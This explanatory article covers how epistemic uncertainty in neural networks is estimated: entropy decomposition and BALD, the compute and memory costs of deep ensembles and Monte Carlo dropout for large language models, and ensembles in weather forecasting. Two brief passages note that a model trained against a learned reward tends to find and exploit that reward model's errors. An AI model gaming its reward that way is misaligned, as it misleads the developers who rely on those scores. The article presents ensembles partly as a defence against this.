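# Estimating epistemic uncertainty in large neural networks: the cost of ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and the cheaper alternatives

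## What epistemic uncertainty is and how disagreement measures it

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for a perfect predictor, because the input does not determine the outcome. The terms come from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*).

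Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty by comparing a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would put 50% on each answer in both cases. Their uncertainty about *kichwa* is epistemic because they could remove it by checking a dictionary (the word means head), whereas their uncertainty about the next flip is aleatoric because no amount of reading would reduce it.

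The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what information the predictor has. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that a predictor given the full physical state of a coin as it leaves the hand could beat chance, so the uncertainty about the flip would become epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same effect in a classifier, where two classes that overlap on one measurement can separate cleanly once a second is added. The two terms therefore have a definite meaning only for a given set of inputs and outputs.

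A large language model predicts text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Each run of an input through the network is called a forward pass. The backbone, which is most of the network, turns the text so far into a list of numbers called features, and a small part on top, the head, turns the features into a probability for every possible next token. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, contrast two prompts. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", the next word is almost fully determined, so a model that spreads its probability over several countries is missing a fact. After "Vänern is", many continuations are good, so even a perfect model would spread its probability.

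According to *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a language model's knowledge typically has gaps in niche technical subjects and events that happened after training. Epistemic uncertainty also tends to be high on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. A question can resemble the training data, however, and still depend on a fact that the data never contained.

### What the estimate is for

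Distinguishing between sources of uncertainty is useful, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, when a system can refuse to answer, delay or gather more information. If it must answer immediately, the source hardly matters.

The simplest use of an epistemic uncertainty estimate is abstention. When the estimate is high, the system withholds its answer or passes the question to a person. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues complain that most work on language models stops there, although the system could also look something up or ask the user what they meant. In active learning, where labels cost money, the estimate helps identify the examples most worth labelling. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, the estimate directs exploration towards situations the system can still learn from. When developers train a system against a learned reward (a network that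 predicts how people would rate an output), a high estimate marks the scores to distrust, since hard optimisation tends to find outputs that the reward network overrates.

All of these uses go wrong if the estimate mixes in aleatoric uncertainty. For example, an exploring agent that seeks out any unpredictability can spend its time observing coin flips, whose outcomes it can't learn to predict.

### A distribution over models

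There is an exact statement of what one would like to measure. Let $p$ be the true distribution of outcomes for some input and $q$ the model's prediction. The standard training loss for such models, log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Its expected value splits in two:

$$\text{expected loss} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$ is the entropy of the true distribution, measured in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting $q$ when the truth is $p$, and is zero only when $q = p$. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the two terms irreducible and reducible loss. Someone who answers 50/50 has an expected loss of 0.693 nats on both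 the coin and *kichwa*, but this loss is entirely irreducible for the coin and entirely reducible for *kichwa*.

However, the formula needs $p$, which nobody has for free text. The Bayesian approach instead considers how much the data leave uncertain. It starts with a prior distribution over possible models and weights each model by the probability it gave to the training data. This yields the posterior distribution, a distribution over models that fit the data. The approach then predicts by averaging the models' predictions using those weights. Where the data determine the answer, the models with significant weight will give much the same prediction, but elsewhere their predictions can differ.

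The averaged prediction alone does not show epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. The average prediction is 50% heads for both, even though we know the first coin's bias exactly and know nothing about the second's. A measure of epistemic uncertainty therefore has to use the individual models' predictions before they are averaged.

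### Splitting the entropy

The standard measure does this by comparing two entropies. In words:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

A member is one network, or one sampled version of a network, in a collection that stands in for the posterior. With $M$ equally weighted members $q_1,\dots,q_M$ and average $\bar q$, the split reads

$$H(\bar q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(q_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(q_m\,\|\,\bar q),$$

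so disagreement is the members' average divergence from their own mean. People usually read the left side as total uncertainty, the average entropy as aleatoric and the disagreement as epistemic. Here is the arithmetic for two members answering a yes/no question, in nats and rounded.

| Probability of "yes" from each member | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
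|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 70% and 30% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 95% and 5% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| 95% and 95% | 95% | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

The top three rows have the same average probability and the same total uncertainty. Two members at 50% both predict a fair coin flip, so their disagreement is zero. At 95% and 5%, the members make nearly certain but opposite predictions, and disagreement accounts for about 0.495 of the 0.693 nats. Members at 70% and 30% yield only a sixth as much disagreement, so the measure is far from linear in the gap between their probabilities. In the bottom row, disagreement is zero whether or not "yes" is correct, because the measure cannot detect an error that all members make alike.

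Disagreement is also a mutual information, the amount we would expect to learn about which member is right by seeing the true answer. If the answer is "yes" in the example with members at 95% and 5%, the weight on the member that gave 95% rises from a half to 95%. The entropy over which member is right falls from 0.693 to 0.199 nats, a drop of 0.495. If both members had given 50%, seeing the answer would not change their weights.

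This is how the measure entered machine learning. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to find the input whose label would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. Computing entropies over many parameters is usually intractable. Since mutual information is symmetric, they could compute entropies over outputs instead, which is trivial for a yes/no question. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, and the quantity is still called BALD. The idea is older. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives query-by-committee, from 1992, as the famous case of labelling the examples on which several models differ most.

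The measured disagreement among $M$ members cannot exceed $\ln M$, so two members never show more than 0.693 nats, even over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. With few members, the measure also underestimates disagreement on average, because each member pulls the mean towards itself. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the measure by $M/(M-1)$, which doubles it for two members.

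With the coin of unknown bias, disagreement among the possible biases shrinks as data arrive. Before any flips, it accounts for 0.193 of the 0.693 nats of total uncertainty. It falls to 0.040 after five heads and five tails, and to 0.005 after fifty of each. The average prediction is 50% in all three cases, so the total stays at 0.693.

The coin example also shows that disagreement can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. Further flipping will remove none of the initial 0.693 nats if the coin is fair, and eventually all of them if it has two heads. The initial disagreement of 0.193 nats is an average over such possibilities and may be far from the correct value for this particular coin. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that BALD estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove,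 and can do so very inaccurately. They think it works in practice for choosing which data to label because it roughly tracks the short-run reduction in uncertainty about the parameters.

Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with two regions of inputs. All the training data come from the first region, where labels are fair coin flips. In the second, the probability of "yes" is either 95% or 5%, and the two are equally likely. The disagreement between these two hypotheses is the same 0.495 nats as in the table. More data from the first region would not reduce it, because those labels carry no information about the second. Five labels from the second region would reduce it to below 0.016 nats on average. Young concludes that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty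 (what more training data removes) and the usual measure (mutual information) contradict each other. The definition still holds if "more data" includes data from new regions, so a high estimate is not in itself a reason to collect more data from the same region.

### Why the entropy of one output is not enough

The entropy of the output from a single forward pass can't replace a comparison of ensemble members, because it measures how spread out the distribution is but not why. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats birthdays as arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns in other facts. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but for a person whom the training text never mentions, the best a model can do is spread its probability over the calendar. If it treats all 365 dates alike, the entropy is about 5.9 nats. A request for a random date has the same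 entropy, but there the uncertainty doesn't come from missing knowledge, and even a perfect predictor couldn't reduce it.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing that some people take for a rabbit and others for a duck, where a network assigns 50% to each. If people really do split evenly, the forecast for the next person should stay at 50% after one person answers "rabbit". If the network merely lacked data, the forecast should move towards "rabbit". An ordinary network treats repeated answers as independent, so its forecast stays at 50% unless it is retrained. An ensemble can update its forecast without retraining by giving more weight to the members that better predicted the first answer. If half the members give "rabbit" 95% and the other half give it 5%, one "rabbit" answer raises the forecast for the next from 50% to 90.5%.

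Houlsby and colleagues describe a problem with using entropy alone to choose which points to label. This method repeatedly selects points near the boundary between classes or in noisy regions, where another label adds little information.

The entropy of a single output is still some evidence of epistemic uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues used a much larger language model as a stand-in for the truth. If the small model was unsure of a token and the large one was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. The two models' entropies were strongly correlated over ordinary text, so the small model's entropy did carry information about the large one's. To remove the correlation, they had to compare tokens within narrow bands of small-model entropy. Within a band, the entropy hardly helps to distinguish a fact the model doesn't know from a sentence that could continue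 in many ways.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether an ensemble predicts reducible loss at individual points in a text better than a single model does. They estimated the reducible loss by comparing models with a stronger reference model, then checked how well it was predicted by a single model's entropy and by spread, a measure of disagreement closely related to BALD. Spread measures how much pooling the members' predictions reduces loss. At the largest sizes they tested in four families of public models, spread explained between 27% and 54% of the variation in reducible loss, and entropy between 10% and 27%, so even spread left roughly half or more unexplained. In their own small character-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

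Disagreement is probably most useful for catching confident mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pooled several question sets and took the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, those that looked safest. Even among these, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Where the members come from

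Everything above assumes a distribution over models, but training a neural network produces a single set of weights. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that a standard network captures aleatoric uncertainty but no epistemic uncertainty. In principle, one could replace every weight with a probability distribution and compute the posterior, but nobody can do that exactly for a network of practical size. For language models, *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that the mutual information between prediction and parameters has no tractable estimator, and uses a variance-based approximation instead.

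So every method has to create its own members. A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, trained independently on the same data. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, switching off a new random selection of units each time, and treats each run as a member.

The choice affects the reported uncertainty, as Young proves for two kinds of training. When training drives every network to the same predictor, disagreement falls to zero even if epistemic uncertainty remains. When the networks instead fit one fixed dataset perfectly, the variance among them, in the case that Young solves exactly, grows with the square of the scale of their random starting weights. Doubling that scale, which engineers choose for other reasons, therefore quadruples the reported uncertainty without changing the data.

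## What a deep ensemble costs

The most direct way to get several members is to train the same network several times. Engineers had long done this to raise accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used it to estimate uncertainty. Their procedure is short:

1. Choose one network design, one dataset, and a loss whose average is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. Log loss has this property, so language models need no change to their usual training.
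2. Give each network its own random starting weights.
3. Train each network on the whole dataset, in its own random order. The networks exchange nothing during training.
4. To predict, run the input through every network and average the probabilities. The differences between the individual predictions give the disagreement.

Training every network on all the data departed from earlier practice. Ensembles of decision trees often use bagging, where each member trains on a random resample of the data. A resample of the original size, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples ($1 - 1/e$). Bagging made the neural networks worse, and random starting weights and shuffling made them varied enough without it.

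The same procedure works when the output is a number, such as a temperature or a reward. Each network $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the variance of the pooled prediction is the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ plus the variance of the $\mu_m$. The first term estimates the noise in the outcome, and the second measures the disagreement between the networks.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The networks' predictions differed more on letters that looked unlike any digit, and least on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

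### How many members

The 2016 procedure used five networks by default. *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) summarises the original finding that five members improve significantly on one network and that going past ten adds little. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) describes a later image benchmark in which five were also sufficient.

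The original results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show why the gains tail off. If members are independent draws from the same training procedure, averaging $M$ of them leaves $1/M$ of the variation between them, so the gain should grow roughly as $1 - 1/M$. The last column below applies that rule, with its one free constant (0.189 nats) set to match the ten-member result.

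| Members | Error rate | Log loss (nats) | Gain over one network | Gain by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | – | – |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.092 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.123 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.150 | 0.151 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The fit is close. By this rule, adding a second member gives half of the gain possible from an unlimited ensemble, far more than any later member adds. Five members give 80% of it and ten give 90%.

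However, these figures measure the quality of the averaged prediction. The members' disagreement on a single input is harder to estimate, because a variance computed from five predictions is noisy. If the predictions are normally distributed, the standard error of the variance estimated from $M$ members is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$ times the true variance, or 71% with five members and 47% with ten. Halving the five-member error takes 17 members. Five members are probably enough to rank inputs that differ greatly in disagreement, but not to measure the disagreement on any one input precisely.

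### Why separate runs end in different places

Training the same network more than once on the same data gives different answers because the loss, as a function of the weights, has many separate low regions, or basins. Training moves the weights downhill from wherever they start, so different starts generally lead to different basins. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), ensemble members with different starting weights and data orders reliably end up in different basins.

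Two networks can have different weights and still make the same predictions. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared image classifiers by their predictions as well as their weights. Independently started networks had nearly orthogonal weights and made different predictions. Networks taken from within a single run made similar predictions, even though their weights often differed considerably.

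The starting weights affect how much ensemble members vary more than the order of the data does. Fort and colleagues found this for images, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report something similar for their small character-level language models, where changing the data order as well as the starting weights raised the spread by only about 4% on average. *How Good is a Single Basin?* recounts an earlier result that may partly explain this. Beyond some point early in training, runs that continue from the same weights with different data orders reach solutions connected by a straight line along which the loss doesn't rise much. Sharing early training saves compute but also makes the members less varied, a trade-off that comes up again with the kinds of ensemble that need less compute.

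### Four accounts

A method can be cheap in one respect and expensive in another, so it helps to keep four accounts:

- extra training compute, in arithmetic operations;
- extra memory for weights, while the system is in use;
- extra compute per token served;
- extra delay before the user gets an answer or an uncertainty estimate.

Take as a reference a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights), trained on 15 trillion tokens. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so serving a token takes $2 \times 70 \times 10^9 = 1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and

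$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations in total. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights occupy 140 GB.

| Account | One model | Five members | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 2.52 × 10²⁵ |
| Memory for weights | 140 GB | 700 GB | 560 GB |
| Compute per token (operations) | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 5.6 × 10¹¹ |
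| Delay | one pass per token | one to five times as long | depends on hardware |

These estimates are approximate because they leave out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. They also assume a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them for each token, so both compute estimates would depend on the parameters in use, while the memory estimate would still depend on all of them. Compression doesn't change the five-to-one ratio in memory. With the weights stored in 4 bits, the five members would take 175 GB and the single model 35 GB.

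The same multiplication holds for small networks. Thuy and Benoit measured an ensemble of eight image classifiers with about 81,000 parameters each. Its training time, evaluation time and memory use were all eight times those of one network.

### What can run in parallel

Ensemble members can be trained in parallel because they exchange no data during training. Five clusters, even in different countries, can train five members in the time it takes to train one. A single cluster can train all five one after another, which takes five times as long but uses the same total compute.

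Serving is more complicated because each token a language model generates depends on the tokens before it. To generate text from the averaged prediction, all five members have to process the same text, and the next token can't be chosen until the slowest member finishes. If each member generates its own answer instead, the texts soon diverge and their predictions can no longer be compared token by token.

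Each member also needs its own attention cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Members can't share a cache because their different weights produce different results. Suppose the reference model has 80 layers with eight key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. The cache then takes about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, or 33 GB for a text of 100,000 tokens. Five members need 164 GB of cache for that text, on top of the 700 GB of weights.

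The ensemble uses less compute if one member writes the answer and the other four score it. Each scoring member computes the probability it would have given to every token of the finished answer. All the tokens are already known, so it can process them together in one forward pass.

Scoring an existing answer takes much less time than generating one. Suppose the hardware serving each member can read 10 terabytes of weights per second and carry out $10^{15}$ useful operations per second. Generating each token requires reading all 140 GB of weights, which takes 14 milliseconds, so a 500-token answer takes 7 seconds. Scoring the same 500 tokens takes $7 \times 10^{13}$ operations, or 0.07 seconds. If the other members run on their own hardware and process the question while the answer is being generated, the uncertainty estimate is ready about 0.07 seconds after the answer.

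Scoring doesn't reduce the arithmetic, though. Each of the four extra members still performs $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token, and its weights still have to be in memory. The only way to reduce compute with full-size members is to run them less often, for instance only on questions where the first model's uncertainty is high.

### What else the money would buy

An ensemble of five networks costs five times as much as a single network, whether each has 81,000 parameters or 70 billion, but the alternative uses for the money change with scale. For a small classifier trained on a few thousand images, four more training runs take hours, and a network five times larger might do no better. Language model developers can predict fairly well how much the loss will fall if they enlarge the model or train it on more text, so they could instead spend the money for another ensemble member on improving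 a single model.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set out two ways of spending an ensemble's training budget on one model. It can have $S$ times the parameters and train on the same tokens, where $S$ is the number of members, or it can have $\sqrt{S}$ times the parameters and train on $\sqrt{S}$ times as many tokens. Applied to the reference model with five members, the choices are these:

| Same training compute spent on | Parameters | Tokens | Memory for weights | Operations per token |
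|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members | 5 × 70 billion | 15 trillion | 700 GB | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| One wider or deeper model | 350 billion | 15 trillion | 700 GB | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| One larger model with more data | 157 billion | 33.5 trillion | 313 GB | 3.1 × 10¹¹ |

The larger model in the last row takes as much compute to train as the five ensemble members, but less than half as much to serve. However, it needs another 18.5 trillion tokens of text worth training on. In most of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' comparisons, the larger model also had a lower loss than the ensemble, although the gap generally narrowed as models grew.

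A developer who trains one larger model instead of a full ensemble will get a lower loss and fewer mistakes, but can't use disagreement between models to find the mistakes that remain. Training the ensemble makes that possible, but the developer gives up the larger model's improvement in loss.

### Is it "prohibitively expensive"?

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls deep ensembles "prohibitively expensive" for modern language models but gives no cost estimate. The description fits some uses much better than others.

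It is most nearly true of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. If a chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, one run of the reference model takes about 4.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $9 million, and four extra members cost another $35 million. A university could not afford this. A large company could for a model of this size, particularly since it would not have to repeat the data preparation and trial runs that came before the first member. For its largest model, the extra runs would take up chips that the company could use to train its next, better model. Researchers can already use smaller language models trained from several independent starts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used three public families of such models, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, and called for larger ones.

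Fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to a narrower purpose, takes far less compute than pretraining. Training the reference model on a further billion tokens takes $4.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, one fifteen-thousandth of the pretraining total. Fine-tuning five versions of one pretrained model therefore adds very little training compute. If fine-tuning changes all the weights, however, the system still has to hold 700 GB and run five forward passes per token. The members also inherit any mistakes from the shared pretraining run, so comparing their outputs reveals little about those mistakes.

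Reinforcement learning requires an intermediate amount of compute. The model generates its own training text, which takes two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on it, which takes six. A run over a trillion tokens takes $5.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 9% of the pretraining compute, so five separate runs would take 44%.

Zhang and colleagues had this setting in mind when they set out to reward a language model for trying lines of reasoning about which it still had something to learn. Their method keeps a second full copy of the language model, initialized with the same weights, to process every token of the first model's reasoning and estimate how unfamiliar it is. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this doubles the memory for model weights and adds at least one forward pass per token. A two-member ensemble whose second member only scored the text would have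 similar memory and forward-pass requirements. A five-member ensemble would need three more copies.

The description above mostly doesn't apply to reward models. A reward model scores a finished answer rather than generating one, so several can score the same answer at once. It can also be much smaller than the model being trained. Suppose each reward model has 7 billion parameters and learns from a million comparisons between pairs of 500-token answers, or a billion tokens in total. Training five of them from a pretrained network takes $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a thirty-thousandth of the reference model's pretraining. They occupy 70 GB. During reinforcement learning, they add $7 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token to the $5.6 \times 10^{11}$ already needed to generate and learn from each token. Going from one such reward model to five increases the whole run's computation by about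 10%.

If each reward model were as large as the reference model, going from one to five would increase the run's compute by 80%. A developer might still accept such a large increase if the alternative is a model that has learned to exploit the errors of a single reward model.

Five small reward models that start from the same pretrained network will share some errors. At this size, it is feasible to make them fully independent by pretraining each one from scratch. Pretraining five 7-billion-parameter networks on 15 trillion tokens each takes $3.15 \times 10^{24}$ operations, half of what one reference model takes.

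### Weather forecasting

Full deep ensembles are used where the networks are much smaller than language models, as in Google DeepMind's weather model FGN (functional generative networks). In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four networks from independent starting weights, explicitly to represent epistemic uncertainty.

Forecasters call a set of possible futures an "ensemble" and each future a "member", so their member count can be larger than the number of separately trained networks. FGN was tested with ensembles of 56 forecasts, which came from four such networks producing 14 each.

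Each forecast covers 15 days in six-hour steps. At every step, the network receives 32 new random numbers, which affect its calculations in the same way everywhere on the globe. These numbers produce the variation between the 14 forecasts from one network. This variation represents aleatoric uncertainty, because the available description of today's weather is incomplete and compatible with many futures. Each forecast uses the same network throughout, so systematic differences between the four groups of 14 come from the networks' training and represent epistemic uncertainty. The final product pools all 56 forecasts, so epistemic uncertainty widens the range of outcomes but is not reported as a separate number.

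Training the ensemble took a modest amount of compute. Each of the four networks has about 180 million parameters and took 490 chip-days on Google's TPUs, over about three calendar days, for a total of 1,960 chip-days. Together they have 720 million parameters, about 1% as many as the 70-billion-parameter reference model.

Using four networks doesn't increase the compute needed for a forecast, because weather services want dozens of possible futures anyway. Each one takes just under a minute on one chip, and producing 56 of them takes the same number of chip-minutes whether they come from one network or from four of the same size. In this case a deep ensemble needs extra training and a little more memory, but adds nothing on the other two measures.

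FGN went into operational use as the basis of Google's WeatherNext 2 model, which issues 64 forecasts at a time. Google extended it for tropical cyclones with the US National Hurricane Center, the UK Met Office and others. In September 2026, Google launched a successor, which it describes in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

Some language-model systems are in a similar position, because they already generate several answers to each question and compare them. Drawing one answer from each of five members takes the same compute per generated token as drawing all five from one model. The saving is less complete than in weather forecasting, because one model can process the question once and reuse the result for all five answers, while each of five members must process it separately. The five members would also need the full 700 GB of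 memory.

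## What Monte Carlo dropout costs and what it measures

Monte Carlo dropout gets all its ensemble members from one trained network, so it avoids the extra training and weights of a deep ensemble. Dropout is a training technique meant to reduce overfitting. For every training example, it switches off each unit in a layer with probability $p$, using a new random selection of units, called a mask. A switched-off unit outputs zero, and most implementations multiply the remaining outputs by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average the same. Since any unit may be missing, the network can't depend on a few units always working together. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends.

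Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at test time. The same input goes through the network $T$ times, each time with a different mask. The average of the $T$ outputs is the prediction, and their variance is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani (2016) trained small networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and asked for predictions far beyond the data. With dropout off, the network gave a clearly wrong value and no indication of uncertainty. The average prediction was still wrong with dropout on, but the predictions varied widely from pass to pass. They used 1,000 passes to draw their plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

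"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" also reports a less reassuring test, in which an image of the digit 1 was gradually rotated. The network classified it as a 1, then a 5, then a 7. Over 100 passes, the outputs varied widely when the network predicted a 5, but it became very confident when it wrongly predicted a 7. Different dropout masks of one network can produce the same error, just as the members of an ensemble can.

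### The variational argument

Gal and Ghahramani justified the method as an approximation to the Bayesian posterior. They used variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. In outline:

1. The simpler family consists of dropout networks. In each distribution $q$, a unit's outgoing weights keep their learned values with probability $1-p$ and are all zero otherwise.
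2. The best $q$ has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior. Writing $\omega$ for the weights, finding it is equivalent to minimising
$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(\text{data}\mid\omega)] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$
3. Drawing one random mask per example gives an estimate of the first term, and this estimate is the ordinary training loss with dropout. If the prior is Gaussian, the second term is approximately a penalty on squared weights, which engineers already use under the name weight decay.
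4. Ordinary dropout training therefore fits $q$, and each later pass with a random mask draws a sample from it.

The argument shows that training looks for the best distribution in this family, but even the best one may be far from the posterior because the family is narrow. Units drop out independently and at a rate fixed in advance. The second term also needs an approximation, since $q$ puts all its probability on a finite set of weight values and the prior is continuous. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) extend the argument to another kind of random network in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*. They acknowledge that the divergence between a discrete distribution and a continuous prior is ill-posed, and use weight decay as a stand-in.

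### Ten to fifty passes

For the 70-billion-parameter reference model, the four accounts come to the following.

| Account | Five-member ensemble | 10 dropout passes | 50 dropout passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training compute (operations) | 2.52 × 10²⁵ | none | none |
| Extra memory for weights | 560 GB | none | none |
| Total compute per token (operations) | 7 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹² |
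| Delay, relative to one model | 1 to 5 times | 1 to 10 times | 1 to 50 times |

The entry for training assumes that the developer would have used dropout anyway. Even then, it may understate the training needed. Dropout takes longer to converge, so Gal and Ghahramani trained for ten times as many iterations as the earlier work they compared against.

Ten dropout passes take twice as much compute per token as a five-member ensemble, so the extra compute at inference eventually exceeds the compute saved in training. That happens after about 36 trillion tokens with ten passes, or 4 trillion with fifty. A research group will probably never process that much text with uncertainty estimates, but a large commercial service might.

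### When the passes can share the weights

Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run concurrently, in the time of one. For a language model, this depends on how busy the server is.

On the hardware assumed earlier, generating a token takes 14 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. If the server has a single user, it can run ten passes in one batch, reading each weight once and applying a different dropout mask to each pass. The arithmetic then takes 1.4 milliseconds, or 7 with fifty passes, but it can still run while the weights are being read, so the delay hardly changes.

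A busy server already batches many users together so that it can read the weights once for all of them. With 100 users in a batch, the arithmetic takes 14 milliseconds per token, as long as reading the weights. Ten dropout passes per user would raise that to 140 milliseconds. To keep the original speed, the server would have to cut the batch to ten users, which would reduce its throughput by a factor of ten.

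Measured times can be close to proportional to the number of passes, even for small networks. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) reports times for a related method that randomly changes each unit's activation function instead of switching units off. One pass took 3.1 seconds, five took 11.1 and ten took 21.0.

Batching works because dropout changes the activations, the values the network computes for each input, not the stored weights. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about adding noise to a language model. Each item in a batch can have its own activation noise, whereas noise in the weights would require a separate forward pass for every sampled model.

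The passes can't share an attention cache, however, because each mask changes the activations stored in the cache. A mask needs its own cache of the whole text to act as one ensemble member throughout an answer. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the cache grows from 33 GB with one mask to 328 GB with ten and 1,640 GB with fifty. The five-member ensemble needs less than that last figure, at 864 GB for its weights and caches together.

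Long caches also slow down an otherwise idle server, because it must read them for every new token. For this text, reading the weights and cache takes 17 milliseconds per token with one mask, 47 with ten and 178 with fifty.

As with an ensemble, the system can reduce the delay by writing the answer once with dropout off and then scoring it under $T$ masks. Arithmetic already limits the speed of scoring, so batching the masks saves little time. Each mask needs its own pass over the question and answer, which takes 0.28 seconds for a 2,000-token question and 0.07 seconds for a 500-token answer. Ten masks therefore take 3.5 seconds on one model's hardware, about half as long as writing the answer.

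### Cutting the passes

The simplest way to save compute and memory is to apply dropout only in the last layers. The system runs the earlier layers once, stores their output and repeats only the rest. If dropout affects the last 8 of the reference model's 80 layers, ten passes take as much compute as 1.9 full ones, and fifty take as much as 5.9. Only those 8 layers need a separate cache for each mask, so the total cache for ten masks shrinks from 328 GB to 62 GB.

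Kamath, Gnaneshwar and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Know Where To Drop Your Weights*, tested this with DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off individual weights instead of whole units. They trained image classifiers on photographs of objects, then used AUROC to measure how well the entropy of the averaged prediction separated new photographs of objects from pictures of house numbers. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

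With 25 passes and a drop probability of 0.1, AUROC was 0.883 when every layer was random and 0.896 when the first 16 layers of a 20-layer network were fixed. Across all settings tested, fixing layers lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. If every layer takes the same amount of computation, fixing 16 of them cuts the total by 77%. Kamath and colleagues expected a larger loss, and suggest that not finding one may mean the full method doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty well. Varying the masks only in the last layers can't reveal errors from the fixed layers, because those errors are the same in every pass.

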